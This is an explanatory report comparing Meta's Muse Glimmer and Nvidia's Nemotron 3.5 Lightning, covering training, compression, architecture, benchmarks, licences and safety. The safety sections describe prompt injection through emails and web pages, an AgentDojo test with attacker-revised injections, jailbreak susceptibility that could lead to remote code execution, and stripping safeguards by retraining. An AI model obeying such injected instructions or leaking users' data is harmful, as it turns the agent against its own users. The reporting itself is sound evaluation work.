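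The next stage was supervised fine-tuning, which is training on examples of good answers. People wrote some of the examples. Others were transcripts from Muse Spark's reinforcement learning, and Meta favoured those from later, more skilful versions of the model. It removed transcripts that revealed Muse Spark's name so that Muse Glimmer would not identify itself as Muse Spark.

A student model trained on a stronger teacher's transcripts practises only on situations the teacher got into, so its own first mistake can put it in a situation it hasn't practised. Meta addressed this well-known weakness with on-policy distillation, in which the student attempts a task itself and the teacher supplies probabilities for each token along the way. The student can then learn to recover from its own errors. Meta found that adding this stage consistently gave better results than going straight from fine-tuning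 to reinforcement learning, but it published no figures for the difference.

The last stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns a reward. The rewards came from automatic checks, success at whole tasks, and models of human preferences. Meta also penalised long reasoning by varying amounts, which produced the model's four reasoning settings: low, medium, high and xhigh. Users can choose among them but cannot switch reasoning off.

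Some of this recipe has Chinese precedents. *Muse Glimmer 30B* credits DeepSeek with showing that small models can learn to reason from a large model's output, and cites Alibaba's Qwen3 as an earlier case of on-policy distillation. Both companies had published those methods for anyone to use. But Meta used its own teacher model, and a recipe like this is of little use without a strong teacher.

For the same reason, outsiders cannot repeat the training. Meta released the full-precision weights, two compressed versions, the perception encoder and a small companion model that speeds up Muse Glimmer, all under Apache 2.0. It did not release the teacher's logits, the transcripts or the training data. Meta's model card describes the data in one sentence, which lists public sources, third parties and "information from Meta's products and services", with no breakdown. Researchers can therefore test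 Muse Glimmer, but they cannot work out how much of its ability comes from the recipe and how much from Muse Spark.

### Quantisation

At full precision each parameter takes 16 bits, or two bytes, so 30 billion parameters take 60 gigabytes. At 4 bits, or half a byte, they take 15 gigabytes. Both figures leave out working memory. Storing parameters with fewer bits is called quantisation, and it loses some accuracy because 16 bits can represent 65,536 different values and 4 bits only 16. To limit the loss, developers usually divide the parameters into small groups, give each group its own scale and round every parameter to the nearest step on that scale.

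Meta gives the full-precision size as 55.7 gigabytes, which matches the text model without the perception encoder. It published a 16.8-gigabyte compressed file for graphics cards with 24 gigabytes of memory and a 19.7-gigabyte one for cards with 32. Meta describes the compression as approximately 4-bit, but dividing file size by the number of text parameters gives about 4.8 bits per parameter for the smaller file and 5.7 for the larger.

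The larger file uses its extra bits where rounding would change the model's predictions most. To find those places, Meta searched many ways of assigning 4, 5 or 6 bits to 418 parts of the model and kept the one whose predictions stayed closest to those of the full-precision version, as measured by the same kind of formula as the distillation loss. Meta estimates total memory use at about 20 gigabytes for the smaller version and 23 for the larger, including the perception encoder, the companion model and a working context.

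Compression reduced accuracy only slightly. Across 15 benchmarks, the full-precision model averaged 75.7%, the larger compressed version 75.6% and the smaller one 74.8%. Compression also did not noticeably lengthen the model's answers, and longer reasoning would have offset some of the gain in speed. Meta published only the averages, which could hide a bigger drop on an individual benchmark.

### Speculative decoding

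Memory also limits speed. To produce one token, a computer has to read nearly all of a dense model's parameters from memory, and on a home machine with a single user this usually takes longer than the arithmetic. Checking a batch of proposed tokens takes little more time than producing one, because the computer reads the parameters only once for the whole batch. Speculative decoding takes advantage of this with a small companion model, the drafter, which works as follows when the main model always picks its likeliest token:

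1. The drafter takes the text so far and proposes the next 15 tokens in a single pass.
2. The main model processes all 15 together and calculates which token it would have produced at each position.
3. The software accepts the proposals up to the first mismatch, puts the main model's own token there and discards the rest.
4. The drafter starts again from that token.

If the first four proposals match and the fifth does not, the main model has produced five tokens in roughly the time of one. The text is the same as what the main model would have written alone. The main model checks the drafter's proposals every few tokens, whereas SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026) describes the drafter as writing an initial answer that the main model then refines.

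On an Nvidia RTX 5090, a high-end consumer graphics card, Meta measured an increase from 74.9 to 233.4 tokens per second. The gains on Apple laptops were smaller, from 23.7 to 37.8 on an M4 Max and from 26.6 to 50.2 on an M5 Max. Hugging Face found the drafter especially useful for structured output such as code, which is easier to predict. Speeds in everyday use may be lower than Meta's figures. Meta ran these tests with the model always picking the most likely token, but it recommends a setting with some randomness, which makes the model's choices harder for a drafter to predict.

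### Meta's scores against Qwen and Gemma

Meta compared Muse Glimmer with two dense models of similar size, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B and Google's Gemma 4 31B. SiliconANGLE reported on launch day that Muse Glimmer had beaten both on half of two dozen benchmarks. Meta's model card lists 22 benchmarks besides two safety tests, and Muse Glimmer scored higher than Gemma on 19 of them but higher than Qwen on only 12. By Meta's own figures, it had clearly passed the leading American model of its size and was about level with the Chinese one, which has slightly fewer parameters.

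The table shows nine of the 22 results, with Muse Glimmer on its high reasoning setting. All are percentages except GDPval-AA, which is a rating.

| Benchmark | Task | Muse Glimmer | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma 4 31B | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP Atlas | Answering questions with outside tools | 75.5 | 62.5 | 54.2 | Meta |
| DeepSearchQA | Web research | 74.6 | 71.1 | 61.7 | Meta |
| Gaia2 | Assistant work in simulated apps | 43.3 | 40.0 | 36.4 | Meta |
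| OSWorld-Verified | Operating a desktop computer | 65.9 | 75.6 | 58.5 | Meta |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 76.0 | 77.2 | 66.6 | Meta (Qwen's score from its developer) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Command-line work | 51.7 | 60.7 | 43.4 | Artificial Analysis |
| GDPval-AA | Professional office work | 953 | 1141 | 811 | Artificial Analysis |
| AA-LCR | Reasoning over long documents | 80.0 | 73.3 | 68.3 | Artificial Analysis |
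| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 83.5 | 84.2 | 85.7 | Artificial Analysis |

Muse Glimmer does best at calling tools and searching the web, which is what Meta trained it for. Qwen is well ahead at operating a desktop and working at a command line, which people also want local agents to do. So the claim in *Muse Glimmer 30B* that the model sets "a new standard" for its size is true only of some agent work.

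The results also differ by who ran the tests. Eight of the 22 sets of scores come from Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, and Qwen wins five of them. The other 14 come mainly from Meta's own runs, though a few rivals' scores come from their developers, and Muse Glimmer beats Qwen on nine of them. The difference does not prove that Meta's testing was biased, since the two groups of tests measure different skills and eight is a small number. But developers know how to get the best out of their own model and rarely put the same effort into a competitor's.

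Gaia2 scores can change a lot with the test's set-up. In Meta's main scorecard, Muse Glimmer scores 43.3, which is 3.3 points ahead of Qwen. An appendix on other languages includes an English version for reference, on which Muse Glimmer scores 73.7 and Qwen 56.6, a lead of 17.1 points. The appendix covers only four of Gaia2's five types of task, but that cannot explain the whole change. If the five types count equally, even a zero on the missing one would lower Muse Glimmer's 73.7 only to about 59. Differences in the software around the model or in the grading must account for much of the rest.

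Several of Gaia2's creators also contributed to Muse Glimmer, and Meta based the design of its artificial lives on principles from the same line of research. Meta says it screened all the benchmarks for contamination, meaning test questions that had leaked into the training data, but this screening cannot remove the advantage of training on very similar exercises.

Other results in the appendix also favour Muse Glimmer. On the multilingual version of Gaia2 it beat Qwen in all ten languages tested, including Chinese, where it scored 56.4 to Qwen's 43.7. On MMLU-ProX, a multilingual knowledge test, Muse Glimmer scored 80.1 and Qwen 80.5, but Muse Glimmer used 2,453 tokens per answer and Qwen 4,532. Someone running the models on a laptop would notice the shorter wait more than the 0.4-point difference in score.

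Meta deserves some credit for publishing ten results on which Qwen won. But it chose the rivals, the tests and most of the settings, and a developer's report, however detailed, can't show how the model performs for other people. Raschka noted the day after the release that Artificial Analysis's composite index placed Muse Glimmer slightly behind Qwen3.6, and thought a few days of use would show where it really ranked.

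### The safety assessment

Under Meta's Advanced AI Scaling Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, Muse Glimmer did not count as "Frontier AI" because it was generally less capable than Muse Spark. Meta's preparedness team still assessed Muse Glimmer as a precaution before the company released the weights, and rated it "moderate or lower" for chemical and biological risk, cyberattacks and loss of control.

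Only the chemical and biological rating came from tests of Muse Glimmer itself. Meta ran six benchmarks of scientific knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting, and Muse Glimmer scored roughly in line with Qwen and Gemma. Kimi K3, which Meta included for context, scored higher on all six, by 2 to 17 points. Meta concluded that Muse Glimmer was unlikely to materially enable new threats, partly because larger open-weight models were already more capable. Meta's separate tests of the practical obstacles that real attackers face led to the same rating.

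Meta's comparison with Kimi K3 turns the Chinese lead into an argument for releasing Muse Glimmer. Moonshot had published the weights of K3, a stronger model, two weeks earlier, which made releasing a weaker one easier to justify. The argument is reasonable for a model of 30 billion parameters. It would be less reassuring if every developer used it in turn, because each release would raise the level of risk that the next developer could treat as normal.

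Meta inferred the other two ratings from Muse Spark 1.0, which had received the same ratings. A weaker model is usually less dangerous, but anyone who downloads Muse Glimmer can retrain it and remove its safeguards, whereas Meta can monitor Muse Spark on its own servers and withdraw it. The model card lists no test of a copy altered in this way.

A user is more likely to be harmed by an agent that leaks private information or follows a stranger's orders. Meta trained the model to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent will read. In a test called Siren AgentDojo, another AI model revised its attacks for up to six rounds. The attacks succeeded 28.4% of the time against Muse Glimmer, 40.3% against Qwen and 25.6% against Gemma.

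The privacy results are similar. CIMemories tests whether a model shares personal details only where a task calls for them. Muse Glimmer's rate of inappropriate disclosure was 26.4%, about half of Qwen's 53.4% but more than double Gemma's 12.1%, although Gemma also left out more of the details it should have shared. On another test, PrivacyLens, 49.2% of Muse Glimmer's helpful replies exposed at least one sensitive item. Running a model at home keeps a user's files away from Meta, but it does not stop the agent from emailing their contents to someone else. Meta recommends that developers add their own guardrails, such as asking a person to confirm any action the agent cannot undo.

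## Nvidia's account of how Nemotron 3.5 Lightning was built

Lightning and Muse Glimmer have nearly the same total number of parameters, but Muse Glimmer uses almost all of them for every token, while Lightning uses about a tenth. Nvidia's launch documents from August cover Lightning's training, scores and speed but give few of the network's dimensions. The dimensions used here come from *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the technical report on Lightning's predecessor. They should also apply to Lightning, because vLLM (2026), the team behind a popular free program for running language models, wrote a launch post with Nvidia's engineers that calls Lightning "architecturally identical" to Nemotron 3 apart from its weights and the parts that speed up generation. In October Nvidia published *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a technical report on Lightning and a larger model.

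### The exact size

Nvidia advertises Lightning as having 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, but rounds both figures down. Its reference page, *LLM Info* (2026), gives the exact total as 31,577,937,344, identical to Nano's. That total presumably excludes Lightning's extra layers for predicting several tokens ahead, since Nano lacks them.

For the active parameters, *Nemotron 3 Nano* gives 3.2 billion, or 3.6 billion "including embeddings". The embeddings are a table that turns each incoming token into a list of 2,688 numbers. A second table of the same size turns the network's final 2,688 numbers into scores for the next token. With a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, each table has about 352 million parameters. The dimensions in Nano's report give this breakdown, in billions of parameters:

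| Part of the network | Total | Used for one token |
|---|---|---|
| 23 mixture-of-experts layers | 29.842 | 1.844 |
| 23 Mamba-2 layers | 0.891 | 0.891 |
| 6 attention layers | 0.140 | 0.140 |
| Input and output tables | 0.705 | 0.705 |
| Whole model | 31.578 | 3.580 |

Leaving out the input table reduces the last figure from 3.6 billion to 3.2 billion. The lower figure is a better measure of computation, because the model only looks up one row of that table and does no arithmetic on the rest.

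### One token's path through the network

Nvidia divides Nano's 52 layers into 23 Mamba-2 layers, 23 mixture-of-experts layers and six attention layers. Muse Glimmer also has 52 layers, but each combines attention with a second stage that processes each token alone, while Nvidia counts these two kinds of work as separate layers. In Lightning, the Mamba-2 and attention layers bring in information from earlier tokens, and the mixture-of-experts layers process each token alone. Every layer adds its result to the token's 2,688 numbers and passes them on.

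A Mamba-2 layer condenses all the earlier text into a fixed quantity of numbers, its state, and updates them with each new token. In Nano each of these layers has 64 heads working side by side. In simplified form, a head calculates:

new state = a × old state + x × B

output = new state × C

Here x is a list of 64 numbers that represents the content of the current token, and B is a list of 128 numbers that determines where in the state that content goes. Multiplying every number in x by every number in B gives a 64-by-128 table, the same shape as the state. C determines which parts of the state the head reads out, and a, a number between 0 and 1, is the share of the old state that remains.

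The layer calculates these values for each token, so training can teach it to keep some information and let the rest fade. If a stayed at 0.9, 35% of a token's contribution would remain after ten more tokens and almost nothing after a hundred. At 0.9999, 90% would remain after a thousand. The whole layer holds 64 × 64 × 128 = 524,288 numbers, regardless of the text's length.

The six attention layers work like Muse Glimmer's and keep a separate record of every earlier token. Nvidia includes them because models built only from layers like Mamba-2 are weak at finding a specific fact in a long text, which agents have to do constantly.

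Each mixture-of-experts layer in Nano has 128 experts that a router can choose from, plus two shared experts that process every token. An expert multiplies the token's numbers by one table of parameters, sets the negative results to zero, squares the others and multiplies them by a second table. *Nemotron 3 Nano* describes the router in words, and the standard formula for such a router has four steps, where h stands for the token's 2,688 numbers:

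1. Score every expert: sᵢ = sigmoid(wᵢ · h). The list wᵢ holds 2,688 learned numbers for expert i, and the sigmoid function converts any number into one between 0 and 1.
2. Choose the six experts with the highest sᵢ + bᵢ, where bᵢ is a small correction explained below.
3. Turn the six scores into weights that add up to one: gᵢ = sᵢ / (sum of the six chosen scores).
4. Add up the results: output = Σ gᵢ × Eᵢ(h) + the outputs of the two shared experts. Eᵢ(h) is the output of expert i, and the sum runs over the chosen six. Implementations may also multiply this sum by a constant.

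Suppose there were only four experts, the router chose two, and the corrections were zero. If the products wᵢ · h were 2.0, 0.5, −1.0 and 1.0, the sigmoid would turn them into 0.88, 0.62, 0.27 and 0.73. The router would choose the first and fourth experts and weight their outputs by 0.88 / 1.61 = 0.55 and 0.73 / 1.61 = 0.45. The other two would not run for this token. When the router chooses six experts out of 128, each layer has more than five billion possible combinations.

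The correction bᵢ helps spread tokens across the experts. Without it, a router tends to favour a few experts early in training, and those improve fastest and attract still more tokens while the others learn little. During training, the software raises bᵢ for experts that receive too few tokens and lowers it for those that receive too many. DeepSeek's researchers developed this method, as well as the combination of many small experts with a few shared ones.

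### Less arithmetic, the same memory

A model performs about two operations per token for each active parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Lightning has 3.2 billion active parameters, excluding the input table, so it performs about 6.4 billion operations per token. A dense model of 31.6 billion parameters would need about 63 billion, nearly ten times as many. Muse Glimmer's layers, with 25.2 billion parameters, need about 50 billion.

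The sparse design saves no memory, because the next token may need any of the 128 experts. At 16 bits each, the 31.6 billion parameters take 63 gigabytes, slightly more than Muse Glimmer's take.

Meta designed Muse Glimmer around a memory limit, whereas Nvidia's case for Nemotron is based on running costs. Nvidia argues that an agent may call a model thousands of times over several hours, that most of these calls are routine, and that the routine calls account for most of the cost and delay. A company with a rack of servers can find more memory more easily than it can save time.

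### Long contexts

Lightning accepts up to 1,048,576 tokens, eight times Muse Glimmer's standard limit. Mamba-2 saves more computation as the text gets longer, because attention layers compare each new token with all the earlier ones. The figure of 6.4 billion operations excludes these comparisons. In six attention layers of Nano's dimensions, each earlier token adds about 98,000 operations to the processing of a new one. At about 65,000 tokens, the comparisons take as many operations as all the arithmetic on the parameters. At a million tokens, they take 103 billion operations for each new token, and would take about 500 billion if Nvidia had used attention in place of the 23 Mamba-2 layers.

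Memory use also grows with context only in the attention layers. At 16 bits, each attention layer stores one kibibyte per token, as in Muse Glimmer, but Lightning has only six such layers. A full context therefore takes about 6.4 gigabytes, compared with 31 gigabytes for 29 attention layers. The states of the 23 Mamba-2 layers add a fixed 24 megabytes in total.

The full-precision weights still fill most of the memory on an H100, a data-centre processor with 80 gigabytes, so Nvidia (2026) validated that version of the model to only 256,000 tokens on a single chip. The compressed version reaches a million tokens on the same chip.

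A model can accept a million tokens without using them well. Nvidia tested this on base models, which have had no training beyond pre-training, using RULER, a test of finding and combining facts scattered through long texts. At 256,000 tokens, Lightning scored 76.9, behind Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B at 82.4 and Google's Gemma 4 26B at 85.7. At a million tokens, Lightning's score fell the least, to 69.6, while Qwen's fell to 56.4 and Gemma's to 72.9. However, a million tokens is well beyond the 256,000 that Nvidia gives as the limit of competing open models.

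The finished Lightning is also behind on AA-LCR, a test of reasoning over long documents. It scored 52.0, against 61.1 for the newer Qwen3.6 35B and 57.6 for Gemma. A fixed-size state cannot preserve every detail of a growing text, which probably explains some of the gap. How much is unclear from the scores, because the models also differ in their data and training.

To train Nano on long texts, Nvidia added a phase of 121 billion tokens, at first using only sequences of 524,288 tokens. This slightly lowered scores on short texts, so Nvidia mixed in sequences of about 4,000 tokens, which improved scores on both short and long texts. The longest sequences in that phase were still only about half the length of Nano's million-token window. With the same architecture, Lightning's base model scored 18 points higher than Nano's at a million tokens, so better training can evidently recover a good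 deal of accuracy at that length.

### Pre-training and post-training

Nvidia pre-trained Lightning on more than 20 trillion tokens, with a cut-off of September 2025. In a second phase, it trained the extra layers that predict several tokens ahead. These layers serve as a built-in drafter for speculative decoding. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), the paper on the model family, reports that they also improve quality modestly.

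According to vLLM, Nvidia distilled Lightning from Nemotron 3 Ultra. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) gives that model's size as 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active. Nvidia's launch documents are vaguer about the distillation than Meta's are about Muse Spark. The model card lists supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning after pre-training but no separate distillation stage. Nvidia says it did not distill the base model, so Ultra's influence must have come later. Muse Glimmer, by contrast, learned from its teacher's probabilities through most of pre-training.

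The fine-tuning examples cover code, maths, science, tool calls and combining information from many documents. Nvidia also trained Lightning for popular harnesses such as OpenClaw and Hermes Agent, the software that gives an agent its tools and manages its work. Users can switch Lightning's reasoning off or cap its length, which Muse Glimmer's users cannot fully do. Nvidia trained Nano to support both options by removing the reasoning from a random 10% of its examples and cutting it short in another 3%.

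For reinforcement learning Nvidia used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), another method from DeepSeek. The model attempts the same task several times, and training strengthens the attempts that did better than the group's average:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

In Nano's training, each group had 16 attempts. If four succeeded and earned a reward of 1, the average reward would be 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each success would get an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. The model learns nothing from a task it always solves, because every attempt earns the same reward. Nvidia therefore removed such tasks before training, and moved from easier tasks to harder ones during it.

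One set of Nano's tasks took place in a simulated office with five databases and 26 tools. The model had to send emails or schedule meetings, and software then checked whether the databases were in the correct state. Nvidia trained on all types of task at once because training on a single type often did lasting damage to other skills. The model card describes a similar mixture for Lightning. Nvidia published one of the new datasets, which is used to train agents to work at a command line.

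Since the architecture stayed the same, comparing Lightning with Nano shows what the new training achieved. Lightning's base model scored 78.6 on the knowledge test MMLU and 77.4 on the programming test HumanEval, close to Nano's 78.5 and 75.0. The finished models differ much more on agent work. Lightning scored 51.6 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, and 24.6 on the command-line test Terminal-Bench 2.1, while Nano scored 34.1 and 8.3. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come after pre-training.

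### Chinese teachers in the training data

The model card also lists the models that generated Lightning's synthetic training data, and many of them are Chinese. Two of the largest synthetic datasets for pre-training, totalling 806 billion tokens, came wholly or partly from Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, which rewrote or translated web pages. In post-training, DeepSeek-V4-Pro supplied maths proofs, code and scientific reasoning. Another DeepSeek model produced 1.9 million maths examples, and Z.ai's GLM-5 produced about 1.3 million chat examples. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 contributed to a dataset on agent work.

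American models also generated some of the data. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b appears throughout the list, and Microsoft's phi-4 rewrote hundreds of billions of tokens of code and maths. The list also includes closed models, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 used for one set of maths data and Gemini 3 and GPT-5 for a private search dataset from an outside supplier. Nobody outside Nvidia can calculate the Chinese models' share of the total, because the card doesn't give the sizes of many sets.

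Lightning is American in its design, hardware and ownership, but part of its skill comes from the Chinese open models it is supposed to be catching up with, which complicates the picture of two national camps. Nvidia used those models as their developers intended and credited them by name. Better Chinese models make this sort of progress easier, at least while their developers keep publishing them.

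Nvidia's internal audits showed that some teacher models occasionally produced reasoning that took the side of particular political entities or promoted nationalistic narratives. Nvidia removed these examples by searching for telltale phrases, and Nano's report gives "our nation/party" as one pattern. Neither document names the teachers responsible. A keyword search would miss slanted reasoning that used ordinary words.

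### What Nvidia published

Nvidia released the finished model, the base model, the evaluation recipes and most of the training data. The main pre-training collections add up to about 12 trillion tokens, including 9.1 trillion of English web text and 1.7 trillion of code. Training used more than 20 trillion tokens, so Nvidia must have repeated some of this material or added other sources. Anyone can download a sample, but access to the remaining code, maths and multilingual data requires approval.

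Several datasets remain private. Some belong to suppliers such as HackerRank and the translation company TAUS, and others are Nvidia's own, including data for software engineering and long documents. So outsiders could not reproduce Lightning exactly, but they could study most of what went into it and reuse the data in another model, which they cannot do with Muse Glimmer.

The OpenMDW-1.1 licence suits this kind of release because it covers data and documentation as well as weights and code. The Linux Foundation explains in *Why We Built the OpenMDW License*, which discusses the earlier version 1.0, that the licence grants rights under copyright, patent, database and trade-secret law. Users who redistribute the materials must keep the notices, but the licence imposes no obligations on the model's outputs. It therefore does not stop a company, Chinese or American, from distilling Lightning.

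One clause of OpenMDW-1.1 deters lawsuits by ending the licence of any user who brings an infringement claim against the licensed materials. Under Apache 2.0, which covers Muse Glimmer, such a user loses only the patent rights. In *For Approval*, Dolan asked the Open Source Initiative in August 2026, on behalf of the Linux Foundation, to recognise OpenMDW-1.1 as an open-source licence. A message in *For Approval* defends the stricter rule by pointing to older approved licences that also withdraw all rights. Nano remains under Nvidia's own earlier licence.

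### Safety

Nvidia gives much less detail on safety than Meta. It used a guard model to filter harmful material out of the training data, and evaluated the result with its own content-safety dataset and another internal one. It also tested for social bias, but only in English. The model card lists these tests but reports no safety scores.

Nvidia warns in the card that optimising Lightning to follow instructions made it "more susceptible to prompt injection and jailbreaking", even though its training included examples of injected instructions. In an agent without adequate guardrails, Nvidia writes, the consequences could extend to remote code execution, in which an attacker runs programs on the user's machine. This is a serious weakness in a model meant to read web pages and issue commands, and Nvidia leaves developers to add the protection.

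### The NVFP4 version

Nvidia recommends a compressed version for everyday use. Its format, NVFP4, stores each number in 4 bits and gives every block of 16 numbers a shared 8-bit scale, so each parameter takes about 4.5 bits. Nvidia used NVFP4 only for the experts, which hold nearly 95% of the parameters, and stored the main Mamba-2 tables at 8 bits. At those sizes, the weights should take about 19 gigabytes instead of 63. When Nvidia compressed Nano to 8 bits, it found that the six attention layers were the most sensitive to rounding, and left them and the Mamba-2 layers feeding them at 16 bits.

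Whether the model runs with 4-bit arithmetic depends on the hardware. Nvidia (2026) lists the GB200, a large data-centre system, as calculating directly in 4 bits. The older H100 and the desktop DGX Spark store the weights in 4 bits but calculate in 16. On those machines, 4-bit storage saves memory and the time needed to read it, but does not speed up the arithmetic.

The compressed model scored lower on nine of the 14 benchmarks Nvidia ran on both versions and higher on the other five. Its largest drops were about three points, on long documents and on fixing software in several programming languages.

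### Nvidia's own scores

Nvidia used its own test software to compare the full-precision Lightning with other open-weight models. The table shows eight of the 14 benchmarks. Qwen3.6 35B and Gemma 4 26B are also mixture-of-experts models, with about 3 billion and 4 billion active parameters respectively. All scores are percentages except GDPval-AA, which is a rating.

| Benchmark | Task | Lightning | Qwen3.6 35B | Gemma 4 26B | Nano |
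|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 51.6 | 70.1 | 57.4 | 34.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Command-line work | 24.6 | 44.4 | 37.2 | 8.3 |
| PinchBench | Agent tasks | 85.4 | 88.1 | 74.7 | 66.1 |
| BrowseComp | Web research | 37.0 | 48.7 | 26.3 | 13.7 |
| GDPval-AA (version 2) | Professional office work | 832 | 1015 | 807 | 473 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 75.4 | 83.4 | 79.6 | 74.1 |
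| IFBench | Following precise instructions | 71.9 | 63.7 | 77.3 | 72.2 |
| AA-LCR | Reasoning over long documents | 52.0 | 61.1 | 57.6 | 32.8 |

Qwen beat Lightning on 13 of the 14 benchmarks, all except IFBench. It also beat Nemotron 3 Super, a much larger 120-billion-parameter model that Nvidia released in March, on ten. Nvidia had good reason to want the opposite result, so this is better evidence of a Chinese lead among small models than anything the company said in public. But Lightning also trailed Google's Gemma on 11 of the 14, so the table doesn't simply show a Chinese model beating American ones.

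Muse Glimmer scored far higher on some of the same tests, with 76.0 on SWE-bench Verified and 51.7 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, though those figures come from different testers using different settings. A gap that wide is plausible because Muse Glimmer does about eight times as much arithmetic per token as Nemotron 3.5 Lightning.

### The two speed claims

Nvidia promotes Lightning on speed, making two claims with different baselines. In its technical launch post, Nvidia says Lightning generates output up to four times as fast as "similar-sized models", but doesn't name the model it used for comparison. "Up to" suggests it was one of the slowest. Nvidia bases its wider speed comparison on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index.

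In its other claim, Nvidia names the rival model. It says Lightning finished 10,000 PinchBench tasks 30% faster than Qwen3.6 35B "at similar accuracy". Nvidia gives Lightning's accuracy there as 86%. On its model cards, the full-precision version scores about three points below Qwen and the compressed version almost five below. "30% faster" could mean 30% less time, or it could mean 30% more tasks per hour, which would cut the time by only 23%.

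*NVIDIA Nemotron 3.5 Lightning and NeMo Switchyard Deliver Faster, Smarter, More Efficient* (Briski, 2026) says that the fourfold speed leads to the 30% gain over other models in the class. The published baselines don't support that link. Agents also spend time waiting for tools and reading their results, so generating text faster shortens only part of the job.

Nvidia attributes the lead over Qwen to higher throughput and the use of fewer tokens. Sparse activation cannot explain it, because Qwen also activates about 3 billion parameters. Nvidia was more precise about Nano, reporting 3.3 times the throughput of an earlier Qwen model with 3 billion active parameters. That test ran on a single H200 processor, with inputs of 8,000 tokens and outputs of 16,000.

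Lightning's speed also depends on how busy the machine is. Nvidia supplies three ways of drafting tokens ahead: the built-in layers and two separate drafters, DFlash and DSpark. vLLM recommends DSpark when a quick response matters and no drafting for maximum throughput. A server handling hundreds of requests already has enough work to fill the processor, and rejected drafts only add to it.

### NeMo Switchyard

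Nvidia's routing library, NeMo Switchyard, chooses a whole model for each request or step, whereas the router inside Lightning chooses experts for each token. Nvidia describes several methods. One starts every job on the cheaper model and moves it to the stronger one when a separate model, acting as judge, detects repeated errors or loops. LangChain used this method in its trial of Lightning with Opus 4.8. Another method looks at recent tool use, sending exploration and serious errors to the stronger model and steady editing to the cheaper one. A third method learns from past work to predict each model's chance of success, then weighs that against cost and delay. The coding company Cognition used the tool-use method to combine Anthropic's Opus 5 with a cheaper Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Costs fell by about 28%, and the score was within 2.8 points of Opus 5 alone.

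## Independent test scores against Chinese models

Alibaba's Qwen scored well ahead of Lightning in Nvidia's own tests and about level with Muse Glimmer in Meta's. Artificial Analysis, which develops neither model, runs the same tests on models from many developers and combines the results into one score, the Intelligence Index. Meta gave Artificial Analysis early access to Muse Glimmer, and Artificial Analysis also tested Lightning in advance, so it could publish both scores at launch. Muse Glimmer scored 35 and Lightning scored 24.

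### How the Intelligence Index works

In August 2026 the index was a weighted average of nine tests. Artificial Analysis (2026) had published the weights in June, with version 4.1:

| Test | Task | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA v2 | Professional office work | 20% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Command-line work | 16% |
| τ³-Bench Banking | Customer service at a bank, using tools | 14% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard questions from many disciplines | 12% |
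| AA-Omniscience | Recalling facts (8%) and not making them up (4%) | 12% |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | 8% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 6% |
| AA-LCR | Reasoning over long documents | 6% |
| CritPt | Physics problems | 6% |

Most of these tests produce a percentage, but GDPval-AA produces an Elo rating, as in chess, on a scale that puts human performance at 1,000. The ratings are based on comparisons of two models' work on the same task, made by a changing panel of strong AI models. To include the rating in the average, Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000. Muse Glimmer's rating of 953 becomes 0.2265, which at a weight of 20% contributes about 4.5 of the model's 35 points.

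The first three tests in the table measure agent work and make up half the index, which should suit both models, since they were built for agents. But the June revision also removed IFBench, the only test on which Lightning beats Qwen3.6 35B in Nvidia's own comparison. Artificial Analysis dropped the test because it no longer distinguished between the best models.

Revisions like this make scores from different versions hard to compare. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) gave Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 a score of 54 in April, but the same model scored 43 on version 4.1.

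Version 4.1.1, which Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced on 6 August, was a much smaller change. It updated the banking test and used a newer model to grade three other tests. Most scores moved by less than a point, and the largest rise was 2.7 points, for Meta's Muse Spark 1.2. Scores from 4.1 and 4.1.1 are therefore close enough to put in one table, though a gap of a point or two means little.

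Artificial Analysis generally gives models instructions but no worked examples and counts their first answer, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. A reasoning model may write as many tokens as its developer allows. Artificial Analysis lists each of a model's reasoning settings as a separate entry. It tested Muse Glimmer on "high", the default, although Meta also offers a higher setting.

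### The scores in August

| Model | Country | Parameters (active) | Score | Version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | China | 753 billion (40 billion) | 60 | 4.1.1 |
| Kimi K3 | China | 2.8 trillion (104 billion) | 57 | 4.1 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | China | 2.4 trillion (95 billion) | 56 | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, 13 August version | China | 1.6 trillion (49 billion) | 53 | 4.1.1 |
| Qwen3.8 27B (xhigh) | China | 27 billion | 52 | 4.1.1 |
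| Inkling (xhigh) | US | 975 billion (41 billion) | 41 | 4.1 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | US | 550 billion (55 billion) | 38 | 4.1 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | China | 28 billion | 38 | 4.1.1 |
| **Muse Glimmer (high)** | US | 30 billion | **35** | 4.1.1 |
| Qwen3.6 35B A3B | China | 36 billion (3 billion) | 32 | 4.1.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | US | 31 billion | 30 | 4.1.1 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | US | 121 billion (13 billion) | 26 | 4.1.1 |
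| **Nemotron 3.5 Lightning** | US | 32 billion (3.6 billion) | **24** | 4.1.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | US | 117 billion (5 billion) | 24 | 4.1.1 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | US | 32 billion (3.6 billion) | 15 | 4.1.1 |

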